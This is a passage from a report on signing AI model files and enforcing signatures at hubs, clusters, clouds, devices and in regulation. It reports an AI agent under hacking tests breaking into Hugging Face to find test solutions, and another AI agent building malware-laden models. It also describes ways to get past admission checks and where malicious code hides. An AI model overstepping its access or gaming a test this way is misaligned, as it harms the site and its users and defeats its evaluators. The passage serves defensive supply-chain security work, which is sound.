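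These results have some weaknesses. Maven Central required signatures throughout the period, so the study can't compare signing before and after the requirement, and has to assume that Java developers are otherwise much like other developers. The statistical tests are also imperfect, since they detected a small change on Docker Hub after PyPI's 2018 decision, which presumably had nothing to do with containers. Some comparisons around the attacks came fairly close to the study's strict threshold for a real effect, so it is safer to conclude that attacks had no large effect than that they had none. Still, the gap between 97 percent and 1 percent is so wide that Maven Central's requirement is almost certainly the main reason for it.

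The requirement was much more effective at getting packages signed than at ensuring the signatures were valid. More than a quarter of Maven Central's signatures in 2023 failed Schorlemmer and colleagues' check, mostly because of problems with keys. In 15 percent of cases the key had expired, and in 7.3 percent the researchers couldn't find it. They counted every expired key as a failure, so some of these signatures were probably valid when developers made them. But among packages whose keys eventually expired, developers had signed 16.8 percent after the expiry date.

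Docker Hub has a perfect score because its tool doesn't let developers upload a bad signature. A model hub that requires signatures should therefore verify each one during upload and reject the upload if verification fails, rather than just check for a file called *model.sig*. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures during upload. Sigstore's single-use keys would also prevent most problems with expired and missing keys.

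Once developers had signed one version of a package, they were about 40 times as likely to sign a later one, except on Maven Central, where nearly everyone signed. Schorlemmer and colleagues attribute this to the effort of getting started, but it could also be that some developers care about security and sign everything. If the main obstacle is getting started, a hub that signs automatically would remove most of it.

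All of these figures predate NVIDIA's and IBM's model signatures, and Hugging Face's 0.1 percent is weak evidence of how many model developers would sign if the hub made it easy. The finding about policy is likely to hold for longer. The hub added a button in May 2026 that hides every derived model from its listings, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). A similar button for unsigned models would put mild pressure on developers to sign, but Docker Hub's experience suggests that it wouldn't achieve much alone. Even after the rise in signing there, developers signed only 1 percent of new containers in 2023.

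A strict rule would also need an exemption for old models. Maven Central waives its requirement for packages it imports from other registries. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models, and many of their authors presumably won't come back to sign them. The hub could start by refusing new unsigned uploads and labelling the older models as unsigned.

### Signatures from authors and signatures from hubs

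Any hub that requires signatures has to decide who signs. If authors sign, users can verify that their files match the author's. If the hub signs, authors have less to do, but users can't detect changes made inside the hub before it signed. Docker Hub's system falls in between, because authors sign their containers but a service run alongside the registry stores the keys.

The Kaggle prototype also mixes features of author and hub signatures. The signature names the author's account, but the hub creates the signature and vouches for the author's identity. The table compares this with a signature that an author makes under an outside identity, such as IBM's. The comparison assumes that users know which name to expect and check it.

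| Attack | Author signs under an outside identity | Hub signs under the uploader's account name |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over the author's hub account and uploads an altered model | Verification fails, unless the thief also has the author's signing login | Verification succeeds |
| A stranger registers the name of a deleted account and uploads a model | Verification fails | Verification succeeds, if the signature identifies the account only by name |
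| An intruder alters files in the hub's storage | Verification fails | Verification fails |
| An intruder gains control of the hub's signing system | Verification fails | Verification succeeds, but the transparency log contains an entry for the false signature |

Stolen accounts are the clearest weakness of hub signing. The hub signs for whoever has logged in, so someone who steals an author's account gets a genuine signature in the author's name. The author might discover the signature by watching the transparency log, but users who downloaded the model before then would have had no warning. Sigstore recommends the log for the same reason as a defence against rogue employees who sign in their company's name.

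A hub could let an organisation lock its repositories, so that the hub refuses any upload to them that isn't signed with an identity the organisation holds outside the hub. A thief with the account password could then publish nothing there without also taking over the login for that identity. Changing the lock would have to require the same login, or the thief could turn the lock off. The lock would work even if most other models on the hub stayed unsigned.

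Programs usually request a model by its account name and model name. If an author deletes an account and the hub lets someone else register its name, the new owner can put a different model at the old address, and programs that still use that address will download it. The hub's signature on the new model would still be accurate, because the account with that name did upload it. Identities from outside the hub can have the same flaw, for example if an email address belongs to an internet domain that later changes hands.

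People can also be wrong about who owns an account. Prompt Risk DB's *organization confusion on hugging face* describes employees who uploaded their company's private models to an organisation account that belonged to an outside researcher. As the owner, the researcher could read and change everything, and uploaded one of the models again with malware added. With hub signing, the altered model could have carried a valid signature from the account the employees trusted. A signature from the company's own login service would have exposed the change.

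### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The cases in the last two rows of the table were hypothetical until July 2026, when an AI agent system that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the system inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and went looking for them.

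The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and began in the software that processes uploaded datasets. One malicious dataset made this software reveal files from the machine it ran on, including passwords and access tokens. Another used a template to run the attacker's code. From there, the intruder moved through Hugging Face's internal network and reached the systems that manage the company's source code.

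On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications after the intrusion. It made a stronger claim about the company's own containers and software packages, which it described as "verified clean", meaning that investigators had checked the files and found them intact.

In its fuller account of 27 July, Hugging Face said that the intruder accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected to the hacking test, and that no other public models or datasets were affected. This is probably right, because the intruder had a narrow goal and Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of its actions. But the reconstruction covered only the actions investigators could recover, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading too much into such findings.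 Even if no unauthorised package went out, the intruder may have been able to send one.

Most users had no independent way to check. Someone with a signed copy of Granite could have verified it against IBM's identity without relying on Hugging Face. A "Verified" badge on a commit would have been much less useful, because Hugging Face stores the keys, performs the check and displays the badge. If an intruder controls the site, users can't trust the keys, the check or the badge.

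Signatures made by the hub would have helped if the intruder had only altered stored files, because the files' digests would no longer have matched the signed manifests. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the intruder gained write access to source code and obtained a key for signing tokens. The Kaggle design relies on the hub's tokens to prove who an author is, so an intruder with the right key could ask Sigstore for a certificate in any author's name. Hugging Face had no such signing service in July, so nobody can say whether this key would have been enough.

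Even then, a public log would have made the investigation easier. Sigstore runs its log separately from any hub, so an intruder at Hugging Face couldn't have erased the entries. Investigators could have listed every signature from those four days and asked the authors which ones they recognised.

### What a new account can publish

On 24 November 2026, a new account on Hugging Face published what appeared to be a version of Meta's Llama. The security company JFrog found that the files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. JFrog concluded that an AI hacking agent had built and uploaded the model, but could not identify the person directing the agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the case.

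The attacker had prepared several ways for the malicious code to run. The configuration file directed the loader to the attacker's Python files, which would run if the user had agreed to run remote code. Two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template contained code that was meant to break out of its sandbox. The stolen data went to another repository on Hugging Face. The agent became the first victim when it tested the model 14 seconds after uploading it and published its own access key and database password.

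Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second malicious model under a new account name. This one had no weights and relied on code outside the pickle files that scanners inspect. Hugging Face displayed no warning. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

Requiring a signature would not have been enough to prevent this. The agent could have created a key, or let the hub sign for it, and the signature would have correctly identified a new, unknown account. A careful user who expected Meta's signature would have rejected the model, but a user looking for an altered Llama from an unfamiliar author would not have known whose signature to expect.

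*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, an account called Mir2k hid a Windows remote-control program after the weights in GGUF files, where loaders never read. The account later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command to unpack and run the program.

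Signatures that link each version to the previous one, as Android's do, would not have detected the change, because the same account made both versions. Five malicious models among more than 3 million is a tiny proportion, but a scan finds only the kinds of attack its author anticipated.

To stop such accounts, a hub would need to do more than check that uploaders hold a key. It could verify their identities, as Google does with Android developers, which would make it harder for a banned attacker to return. The account in JFrog's case changed its name but kept its internal identification number. If a hub included each account's number in its signatures, users' software could recognise a renamed account and detect when a stranger had taken over a deleted account's name.

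However, many uploaders are hobbyists who publish compressed or fine-tuned versions of other people's models, and some would leave rather than show an identity document. A hub could exempt uploaders with a small audience, as Google does for students and hobbyists. To be safe, the audience limit would have to be quite low, since the most popular of Düzgün's five malicious models had only 1,488 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

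### Whether Hugging Face is a chokepoint

A Hugging Face rule against unsigned uploads would affect a large share of publicly shared AI models. Huang (2026) states in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and that over 200,000 companies use it. Several widely used loaders fetch models from Hugging Face by default, so a model missing from the site is harder to find and run.

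Most people who want a genuine copy of Granite or Qwen don't care which site it comes from, and would be happy for a model hub to reject fakes. Hugging Face could start by requiring signatures from the few developers and repackagers who account for most downloads, which would protect many users without affecting most hobbyists.

Hugging Face's size is much less help in enforcing a binding rule, because an author whose model it rejects can use another hub, a personal website or a file-sharing link like Mistral's. One of the malicious models in Düzgün's scan also had a copy on Ollama. When a hub removes a model, the copies people have saved remain. App stores face the same problem on Android, where Google now checks apps on the phone itself, but a hub has no software on its users' machines that could check models.

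On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The deal had not closed by 4 December, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. NVIDIA already signs its own models in its NGC catalog, so it has the tools to introduce signing at Hugging Face, but Jensen Huang's announcement of the deal doesn't mention plans to do so.

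NVIDIA would also have to be careful about whose signatures it accepted. Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to "every model builder", including those who use competitors' chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). If NVIDIA could reject signers at its discretion, competitors would have good reason to object. Accepting any account's signature would be easier to defend, but under that rule the hub would also have accepted the fake Llama.

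## Clusters, clouds and closed devices that control every load

A hub cannot control a model after someone downloads it. A company that runs models on its own cluster has much more control because it owns the machines, chooses the loaders and limits what its staff can do. It can therefore meet Anderson's conditions without help from Hugging Face or vLLM's developers, but it still has to put the check somewhere the models pass through.

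### Admission control in Kubernetes

To run a program on a Kubernetes cluster, an engineer sends a request to a central service, the API server. The request describes a pod, which is a group of one or more containers that run together on one machine. The request also specifies the container images (the packaged programs) to fetch, the disk volumes to attach and the settings to use.

Admission control is the step at which the cluster accepts or rejects a request. According to Kubernetes, it happens after the API server has identified the sender and confirmed their permissions, but before the server saves the request. Some admission controllers may first change the request, for example by adding a helper program. Others then check the result, and if any controller rejects it, the whole request fails.

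Engineers who can only send requests to the API server cannot bypass a signature rule at admission. The cluster's administrators can, because they configure the controllers. Someone with administrator access to one machine can also bypass the rule by starting a container there without going through the API server.

Administrators can also weaken the rule by accident. If an outside checking program crashes or responds too slowly, a setting decides what happens to the request. groundcover's *Kubernetes admission controllers* explains that "Fail" rejects the request and "Ignore" lets it through. An older Kubernetes controller for checking images has a similar option, and the sample configuration in its documentation allows everything if the checker fails. This controller also passes the checker notes from the engineer, such as a request to "break glass" and override the policy in an emergency.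 Kubernetes doesn't verify these notes, so a checker that accepted them without its own verification would let anyone skip the rule.

### Models packaged as container images

Admission control already works well for ordinary container images. A request can identify an image by its digest, and the admission controller can look up a signature on that digest before the pod starts. The container runtime then fetches the image with that digest, so nobody can substitute another image after the check.

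Models can use the same machinery if somebody packages them in the same format. *How OCI artifacts will drive future AI use cases* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a packaging standard called ModelPack and notes that existing Sigstore tools can sign and verify the packages. Recent versions of Kubernetes can attach such a package to a pod as an image volume, which appears to the model server as a read-only folder.

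*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) tested this with Kyverno, an open-source program that checks Kubernetes requests against an administrator's rules. The rules required every model to come from the cluster's own registry, be named by digest and be signed with the cluster operator's key. The cluster admitted one of seven test pods set to load models. It refused an unsigned model and a model signed with a stranger's key.

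It also rejected a model signed with the right key. The rules required a second signed document, a bill of materials describing the model, and the one for this model listed a licence that the site doesn't allow. A similar rule could require a signed test result for the exact digest in the request, which would block a compressed copy that nobody had tested.

Mikhalev's cluster accepts only the operator's own key, so the original developer doesn't have to sign anything. A hub or a loader can't easily avoid relying on the developer's signature. The operator can examine an unsigned model, or a compressed copy from a volunteer, and sign it for use on that cluster. CoSAI likewise wants consumers of models to decide which policies to enforce, partly so that they can react quickly when a supplier is compromised.

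The operator's signature is only as reliable as the checks made before signing, and people tend to skip those checks. The signature on one of Kubernetes' own images shows that the image went through the project's official release process, but not how it was built. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) explains that a user who wants to check the build records has to know, for every project, who builds the image, which identity signs the record and which source code the image should come from.

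An operator could save some work by accepting publishers' Sigstore identities directly, but would then depend on Sigstore. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a flaw that made Sigstore's short-lived certificates last forever, so an attacker could turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access. A cluster that accepts only its operator's key is not exposed to this flaw, but the operator has to guard that key.

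### Four ways to deliver a model in KServe

Most companies keep their model files in a storage bucket or on a hub instead of packaging them as images. A helper program in the pod downloads the files when the pod starts. The request to create the pod contains only the files' address, and the cluster accepts that request before the download begins, so no admission rule can examine the downloaded bytes.

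Kliukovkin compared four ways in which KServe can deliver a model to a server.

| Delivery path | What fetches the model | Does the machine keep a copy for the next pod? | Can admission control tie its approval to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A container that holds the model and runs beside the server | The machine's container software | Yes | Yes |
| An image volume | The machine's container software | Yes | Yes |
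| A container image that the helper program fetches | The helper program | No | No |
| Loose files in a bucket or on a hub | The helper program | No | No |

On the third path, the model is in a container image that may have a valid signature, but the image's address appears in the request only as an instruction to the helper. An admission checker looks for images in the standard Kubernetes fields, so it misses this one. Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, for example, finds the images in an ordinary pod request automatically, but an administrator has to tell it where to look in other kinds of request.

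A more advanced checker could look up the address, find which version it leads to and write that version's digest into the request. But someone could change the files between the lookup and the download, and only a program that handles the downloaded bytes can compare them with the digest. Kliukovkin's rule is therefore to check at admission if the request identifies the exact bytes, and otherwise where the bytes arrive.

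At the time of the July 2026 study, checkers such as Kyverno needed special configuration to find the model in an image volume. Kliukovkin saw this as a gap in configuration rather than design, and Mikhalev's October test supports that view.

### The cost of each path

Kliukovkin timed every path except the third, which was left out because KServe's maintainers were still reviewing its code. The tests ran on one rented Amazon server with 32 gigabytes of memory, using random data files the size of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. The results for the largest size, 140 gigabytes, were as follows.

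| Delivery path | First start on a machine | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Container beside the server | 77 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Download from a bucket | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

The first start takes twice as long from an image as from a bucket because the container software writes the whole package to disk and then unpacks it onto the same disk. After that the machine has a copy, and another server can start almost at once. Loading from a bucket leaves no copy to reuse, and each new server needs another 140 gigabytes of free disk space while it runs.

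These differences matter for signatures because a company might move its models into container images just to save time, and its admission rules can then verify those models. Red Hat's *Storing models* lists faster starts and less disk use, but not signature checks, as benefits of container storage.

The absolute times depend on disk speed, and the tests left out real network delays because the bucket was on the same server. Kliukovkin also wrote the image volume feature, but published the test scripts and raw data so others can repeat the comparison.

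### Checking models as they download

Kliukovkin's proposal to check signatures in KServe's helper program covers the models that stay in buckets and on hubs. KServe had already accepted a feature that lets the helper decrypt protected models, so its maintainers were used to the helper handling security tasks.

The proposal offers two checks. An engineer can write the expected digest into the request, and the helper refuses anything else. Or the engineer can name an acceptable signer, and the helper verifies an OMS signature. Naming a signer is more convenient when models change often, but an attacker who controls the storage could replace the current model with a different model signed by the same company, or with an older version, perhaps one with a known flaw. Kliukovkin's design therefore also checks the model's name and, where possible, its version. How to make sure that a version is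 the latest remains an open question.

An administrator chooses whether the whole cluster uses the strict setting, which fails closed, or the milder one, which only reports problems. The administrator can also make exceptions for individual teams. Teams can't make their own exceptions, because a careless team could then turn off its own protection.

Hashing adds almost no time if the helper does it during the download. Even a separate pass added only 7 percent for a 14-gigabyte model, but 53 percent for the 140-gigabyte one, because the server could still hold the smaller file in memory. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself. That check involves a few cryptographic operations and possibly some network requests, so the time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

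The proposal, KServe request for comments #5789, was still under review in July 2026, and KServe doesn't appear to have adopted it since. Anyone who wants this protection on the download path today has to build it or use a separate tool.

### The model validation operator

The closest existing tool is Sigstore's model validation operator. ("Operator" here is Kubernetes' word for a program that manages something on the cluster automatically.) Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes how it works:

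1. An administrator installs the operator and creates a record that gives the location of the model and its signature, the expected signer and the login provider.
2. An engineer adds a particular label to any pod that should have its model checked.
3. When the pod's request reaches admission control, the operator sees the label and adds a checking program to the pod.
4. The checking program runs before the model server and verifies the OMS signature. If verification fails, the server never starts.

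The expected signer's name is kept in the cluster, so an attacker who controls only the storage can't change it. The checking program runs inside the pod, where it can read the files, unlike a check that has access only to the request.

The main weakness is that the operator checks only pods with the label, so a model loads unchecked if an engineer forgets the label or deliberately leaves it out. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. An administrator could write a second admission rule that rejects pods without the label, but would then have to decide which pods load models. Requiring the label on every pod that requests a GPU would cover most large models but miss small ones that run on CPUs.

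Sigstore called the operator an early proof of concept and gave it alpha status. The operator allowed only one record for each namespace, a division of a cluster that usually belongs to one team, so a team that used models from several signers would have had trouble. Sigstore hoped to add checks that would reject a bad model before the cluster accepts the pod.

Red Hat donated the original code and distributes its own version with its signing product. According to Red Hat, this version, like the original, adds checking programs to pods and uses the same verification software, so the customer mainly gets packaging and easier installation. Red Hat has also considered adding model signatures to its broader security product for clusters. *ACS Support for LLM Model Signature Validation Early-Preview*, an unresolved planning entry, lists as a dependency how the product will recognise a model.

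Kliukovkin criticises the operator because it isn't integrated with KServe. It verifies files that are already on a volume, and plays no part in KServe's downloads, error reports or rules for individual teams. It also can't check a model against a fixed digest. But KServe can attach a disk volume that already contains a model. A check tied to downloads could miss that model, and the operator is designed for this case. A company that uses both buckets and disk volumes would probably want both the operator and a download check.

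### Changes after the check

The helper program verifies the model and exits, and the server then reads the files from a shared disk volume. If somebody changes the files in between, the server loads an unverified model. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

The gap can reopen much later, because Kubernetes usually restarts a crashed server inside the same pod without running the helper again. An attacker could therefore replace the weights on the volume while the server is working normally, then make it crash so that it loads the replacement when it restarts.

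An outsider who controls only the storage bucket can't do this. The attacker has to be inside the cluster already, in one of these positions:

- **A neighbouring container.** Pods often include small extra programs, for example to collect logs. If one of them is malicious and can write to the model's volume, it can change the files.
- **A person who may run commands in the pod.** Companies give engineers this permission to fix problems, and it allows them to edit files as well.
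- **An administrator of the machine**, who can reach every container's files from outside.

Kliukovkin's design assumes that all of these are trustworthy. It makes the volume read-only for the model server, which stops a compromised server from changing its own weights but doesn't stop a neighbour with write access. The Sigstore operator has an experimental mode that shortens the gap by keeping a checking program running to repeat the verification. Sentry's method of hashing the weights in the GPU's memory would check them after the last copy. An image volume is read-only for the whole pod, so it deals with the first two attackers fairly simply. None of these measures reliably stops the machine's administrator, who could also interfere with the checking program.

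Engineers may be able to load an unsigned model without tampering with any files. Suppose a researcher has permission to run an approved container that includes Python. The admission rule verifies the container and finds no model in the request. Once the container starts, the researcher downloads an unsigned model from Hugging Face and loads it.

To prevent that, the company has to block outbound connections and approve only containers that can't run arbitrary scripts. Mikhalev's cluster was designed to have no outbound connections, and all its software and models arrived in one signed file. But until 20 October, it had an unintended way out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

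A company can reasonably impose such limits on a cluster that serves a few finished models to customers. The same limits would make work very difficult on a research cluster, where people create new models all day and need to load them immediately.

### What managed clouds check

A cloud company could in principle check signatures for all its customers, but much depends on what it rents to them. A customer who rents a whole virtual machine with a GPU controls the operating system and chooses the loader. The cloud company supplies the hardware and sees encrypted downloads and ordinary memory use, so, much like the Linux kernel, it can't distinguish weights from other data.

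With a managed service such as Amazon's Bedrock, the customer hands over the weights and the cloud company loads them with its own software. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation, a customer could import a model from a storage bucket if its weights were in the safetensors format, Amazon supported its architecture, and it was within a size limit. Amazon did not ask for a signature from the model's publisher.

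These import rules keep out pickle files and reduce the need for Python code from the publisher. But if someone tampers with a customer's bucket, the customer could import altered weights that meet every requirement.

Amazon could add a signature check with little technical difficulty, since every import passes through its software, which customers can't edit. Deciding whose signature to require is harder. People use such services largely to run models they have fine-tuned themselves, so the customer is the natural signer. The service could let each customer register a key and then refuse any import without a matching signature. This protective rule would guard the model on its way from the customer's training machines to the cloud. A binding rule would need a list of signers that the customer can't change, and Amazon would have to turn away paying customers who weren't on it.

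### Remote attestation

So far the operator of the machines has been the one who decides which models may run, and everyone else has had to trust the operator. Remote attestation lets an outside party check what the operator's machine has loaded. In outline, it works like this:

1. As the machine starts, protected hardware records the digest of each piece of software that it loads.
2. The outside party sends the machine a random number.
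3. The hardware signs the digests and the random number with a key that only it holds. The number shows that the answer is new and not a recording of an earlier one.
4. The outside party verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the digests with a list of approved software.

The outside party can then refuse to send something the machine needs, such as a decryption key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that in an ordinary cluster, a pod proves its identity to a service that stores secrets, and that service trusts whatever Kubernetes reports about the pod. An administrator who controls Kubernetes could falsify those reports. With attestation, the decision to release a secret depends on evidence from the hardware instead.

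A developer can use attestation to restrict the operator by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to machines that run approved software. The operator then can't load that model with altered server software, but can still get an unencrypted model elsewhere and run it on the same hardware. Keeping unapproved models off the machine requires a further rule, either built into the software that the machine must run or imposed by someone whose cooperation the operator needs.

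The evidence also doesn't automatically include the weights. If the hardware records only the operating system and the model server, the outside party learns nothing about which model the server loaded, unless that server is known to refuse unsigned weights. An Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes a standard for a chain of signed evidence that would cover the weights, any compression, the deployment and finally the model's answers. Sharif points out that Sigstore's signatures cover model files in storage but not what a running model produces.

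Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known system that applies attestation to AI. Apple announced it in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone's own model. The servers use Apple's own chips and secure boot, and run only code that Apple has signed. Administrators have no remote command line from which to start other software. Apple publishes the digests of the server software in a transparency log and lets outside researchers inspect the software. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in the log can read it.

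This rule protects users and also restricts Apple's own staff. If an administrator altered a server's software, iPhones would stop sending it data. Apple could still sign and list bad software, but the listing would be public, so researchers might notice. Users also have to trust Apple's hardware, because Apple makes the chips that produce the evidence.

### Models on phones and in browsers

Phone makers control the device, the operating system and the built-in model, so they have more power over model loading than almost anyone else. So far they have mostly used that power to control their own models.

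Apple includes a language model with its recent operating systems. App developers can use it and can train an adapter, a small file of adjustments, to make it better at one task. When Apple introduced this in 2025, it let anyone in its developer programme train an adapter and test it locally, but an app that Apple distributed could use an adapter only if it had an entitlement, which is a permission Apple grants to a developer. The app's signature covers the entitlement, so nobody can add it afterwards without Apple's approval.

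The owner of an ordinary iPhone can't bypass the rule, because the owner can't grant the entitlement. But Apple approves the developer and the app, and the entitlement is not a signature on a particular adapter, so a developer who has it could distribute a badly trained adapter.

Google's arrangement on Android has a similar effect. A system service called AICore holds Google's small Gemini Nano model. Apps can send the service text and receive answers, but they can't give it different weights. The phone's owner normally can't either, although some Android phones let owners unlock the startup software and install a modified system.

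Neither company applies such a rule to models that apps supply. An iPhone or Android app can include a loader such as llama.cpp, download weights from Hugging Face and run them, and several popular apps do. Apple's signature covers the loader, because the processor executes it. It also covers weights packaged inside the app, but not weights the app downloads later, which are ordinary data.

Firefox instead restricts where its built-in AI features can load models from. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, maintains a list of approved addresses, and the browser refuses models from anywhere else. The list alone wouldn't detect altered files at an approved address. It is meant to protect users, and an owner who objects to it can build a copy of Firefox without it because the browser is open source.

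Apple is probably in the best position to go further. It reviews every app in its store and could refuse apps that load weights without a signature from an approved party. The iPhone's kernel would stop owners from installing an altered loader. This would extend the hospital scanner's arrangement to a very large number of phones. However, a web page could still download a small model and run it in the browser with JavaScript and the phone's graphics processor. To prevent this, Apple would have to restrict what web pages may calculate.

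## What regulators could require, and of whom

A regulator can make a company adopt a check it would not choose for itself, provided the company is located where the regulator can reach it. Apple, for example, has little reason of its own to restrict what web pages may calculate, but a law could oblige it to. Governments have required very little on model signatures. Most official texts on the subject are advice, and the binding ones apply to people who make, sell or buy AI products. None is aimed at the loaders, hubs and clouds that could refuse an unsigned file.

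### Advice from security agencies

*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and federal agencies. Its advice on signatures concerns training data. Organisations should sign each original dataset, and anyone who revises a dataset should sign the new version. Organisations should also abort a training run if the database holding the data fails its certificate check when the run starts. This rule fails closed, but it applies to training data and not to the finished weights.

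For a finished model from another company, the agencies recommend asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This goes further than a signature on the weights, which would not have revealed the poisoning of the coding assistant. But the assistant's developer could honestly have certified its data, because it didn't know about the planted pages.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) covers the models themselves in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026. It advises organisations to check models with digests and digital signatures, and to keep a registry of the versions they have verified, tested and approved. It warns that a signature check can't reveal changes made before publication. A company that followed all of this advice would end up with something like Mikhalev's cluster, which admits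 only models that the operator has signed. The guidance is voluntary, however, and the Centre leaves each organisation to choose its measures based on its own risk assessment.

### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is worded more strictly, but it is voluntary. A company has to meet the code's "shall" requirements only if it wants to claim that it follows the code. One of these requirements is that developers release digests for the model components they make available, so that others can verify the components' authenticity. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the same provision in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223.

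A developer could also comply by posting only a digest on the model's hub page, which is a poor way to establish authenticity. A signed manifest would serve the stated purpose much better.

Both texts also address system operators, the organisations that deploy AI in their own infrastructure. Operators need a process for authenticating their models, and must re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. If they choose a model that isn't well documented or secured, they must be able to justify the choice in writing and take measures to reduce the risk. An operator can therefore override the lack of a signature if it meets those two conditions.

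These texts largely do not cover hubs. The UK government considers that organisations that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them are probably not in scope. Neither document covers academics who build systems purely for research. No law appears to back the ETSI standard so far, since its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. A customer could still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

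### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the companies that provide them. These rules began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission could start enforcing them a year later and can recall a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary.

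The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Most of it concerns how developers assess, reduce and report dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. One commitment is to protect the model itself, mainly against theft and leaks. According to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign up to the code agree to keep a registry of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and limit who can reach them. The detailed measures don't include signing the model.

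These security duties end when the developer makes the weights public. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download. Both exceptions make sense for a rule meant to keep weights secret. But tampering with downloaded copies becomes a problem only after publication, when the code's security duties no longer apply.

Under the code, a developer should also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its risks turn out to be unacceptable. A company that offers a model only through its own website can switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can ask hubs to delete their copies, but nothing in the code would make a loader refuse the copies people have saved.

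### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers, importers and distributors of "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices. The duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents starts on 11 September 2026, and most other obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm BCLP.

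The Act requires products to have security appropriate to their risks, as set out in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Products must also protect their programs, settings and data against changes the user hasn't authorised. This wording makes the rule protective, because the user can authorise the change.

Suppose a company sells a dictation program that downloads its speech model from a hub. The company would have to consider what happens if somebody alters the model. A signature check would be an obvious remedy, but the Act doesn't prescribe it, and a digest built into the program would work as well for a model that never changes. Either way, the duty falls on the dictation company, and the hub and the model's author may have none.

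It is less clear whether a file of weights is itself a product. The Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that someone else's code reads. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's non-binding guidance limits the Act to software that a user obtains and runs, not software accessed remotely. The dictation program is therefore easier to classify than the weights inside it or a chatbot on a website.

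Hubs get a fairly clear exemption. Under *EU Cyber Resilience Act Recital 20*, as reproduced by Prighter, hosting products on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting them on the market. A hub becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. It might instead count as an "open-source steward", a category with lighter duties for organisations that support open-source software meant for commercial use. BCLP notes that such support can include hosting. Neither role requires a hub to refuse unsigned uploads.

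### Pentagon purchasing

A government can also set conditions on what it buys. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises a US defence law that has a subtitle on AI. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its AI, and section 1513 calls for a risk-based framework of security requirements for the AI it buys, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Section 1513 applies mainly to the government itself, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* notes, so it would affect suppliers through their contracts.

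The Pentagon could require model signatures in that framework. Like the company with its own cluster, it owns the machines and can turn away a supplier who won't sign. But no such requirement appears in the published summaries.

The same law bans some models based on who made them. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the Pentagon must keep "covered" AI off its systems and remove any already there. The definition of covered AI in AGORA, a database of AI laws, names the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the investment company High Flyer, and extends to any entity in which High Flyer owns at least 20 percent.

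An administrator enforcing a ban like this could recognise an original DeepSeek release by its signature, if it had one, but the lack of a valid signature would not rule out DeepSeek as the source. A volunteer's compressed copy would no longer carry a valid signature, and anyone smuggling the model in would delete the signature. To enforce the ban reliably, the Pentagon would have to refuse every model whose origin it had not confirmed.

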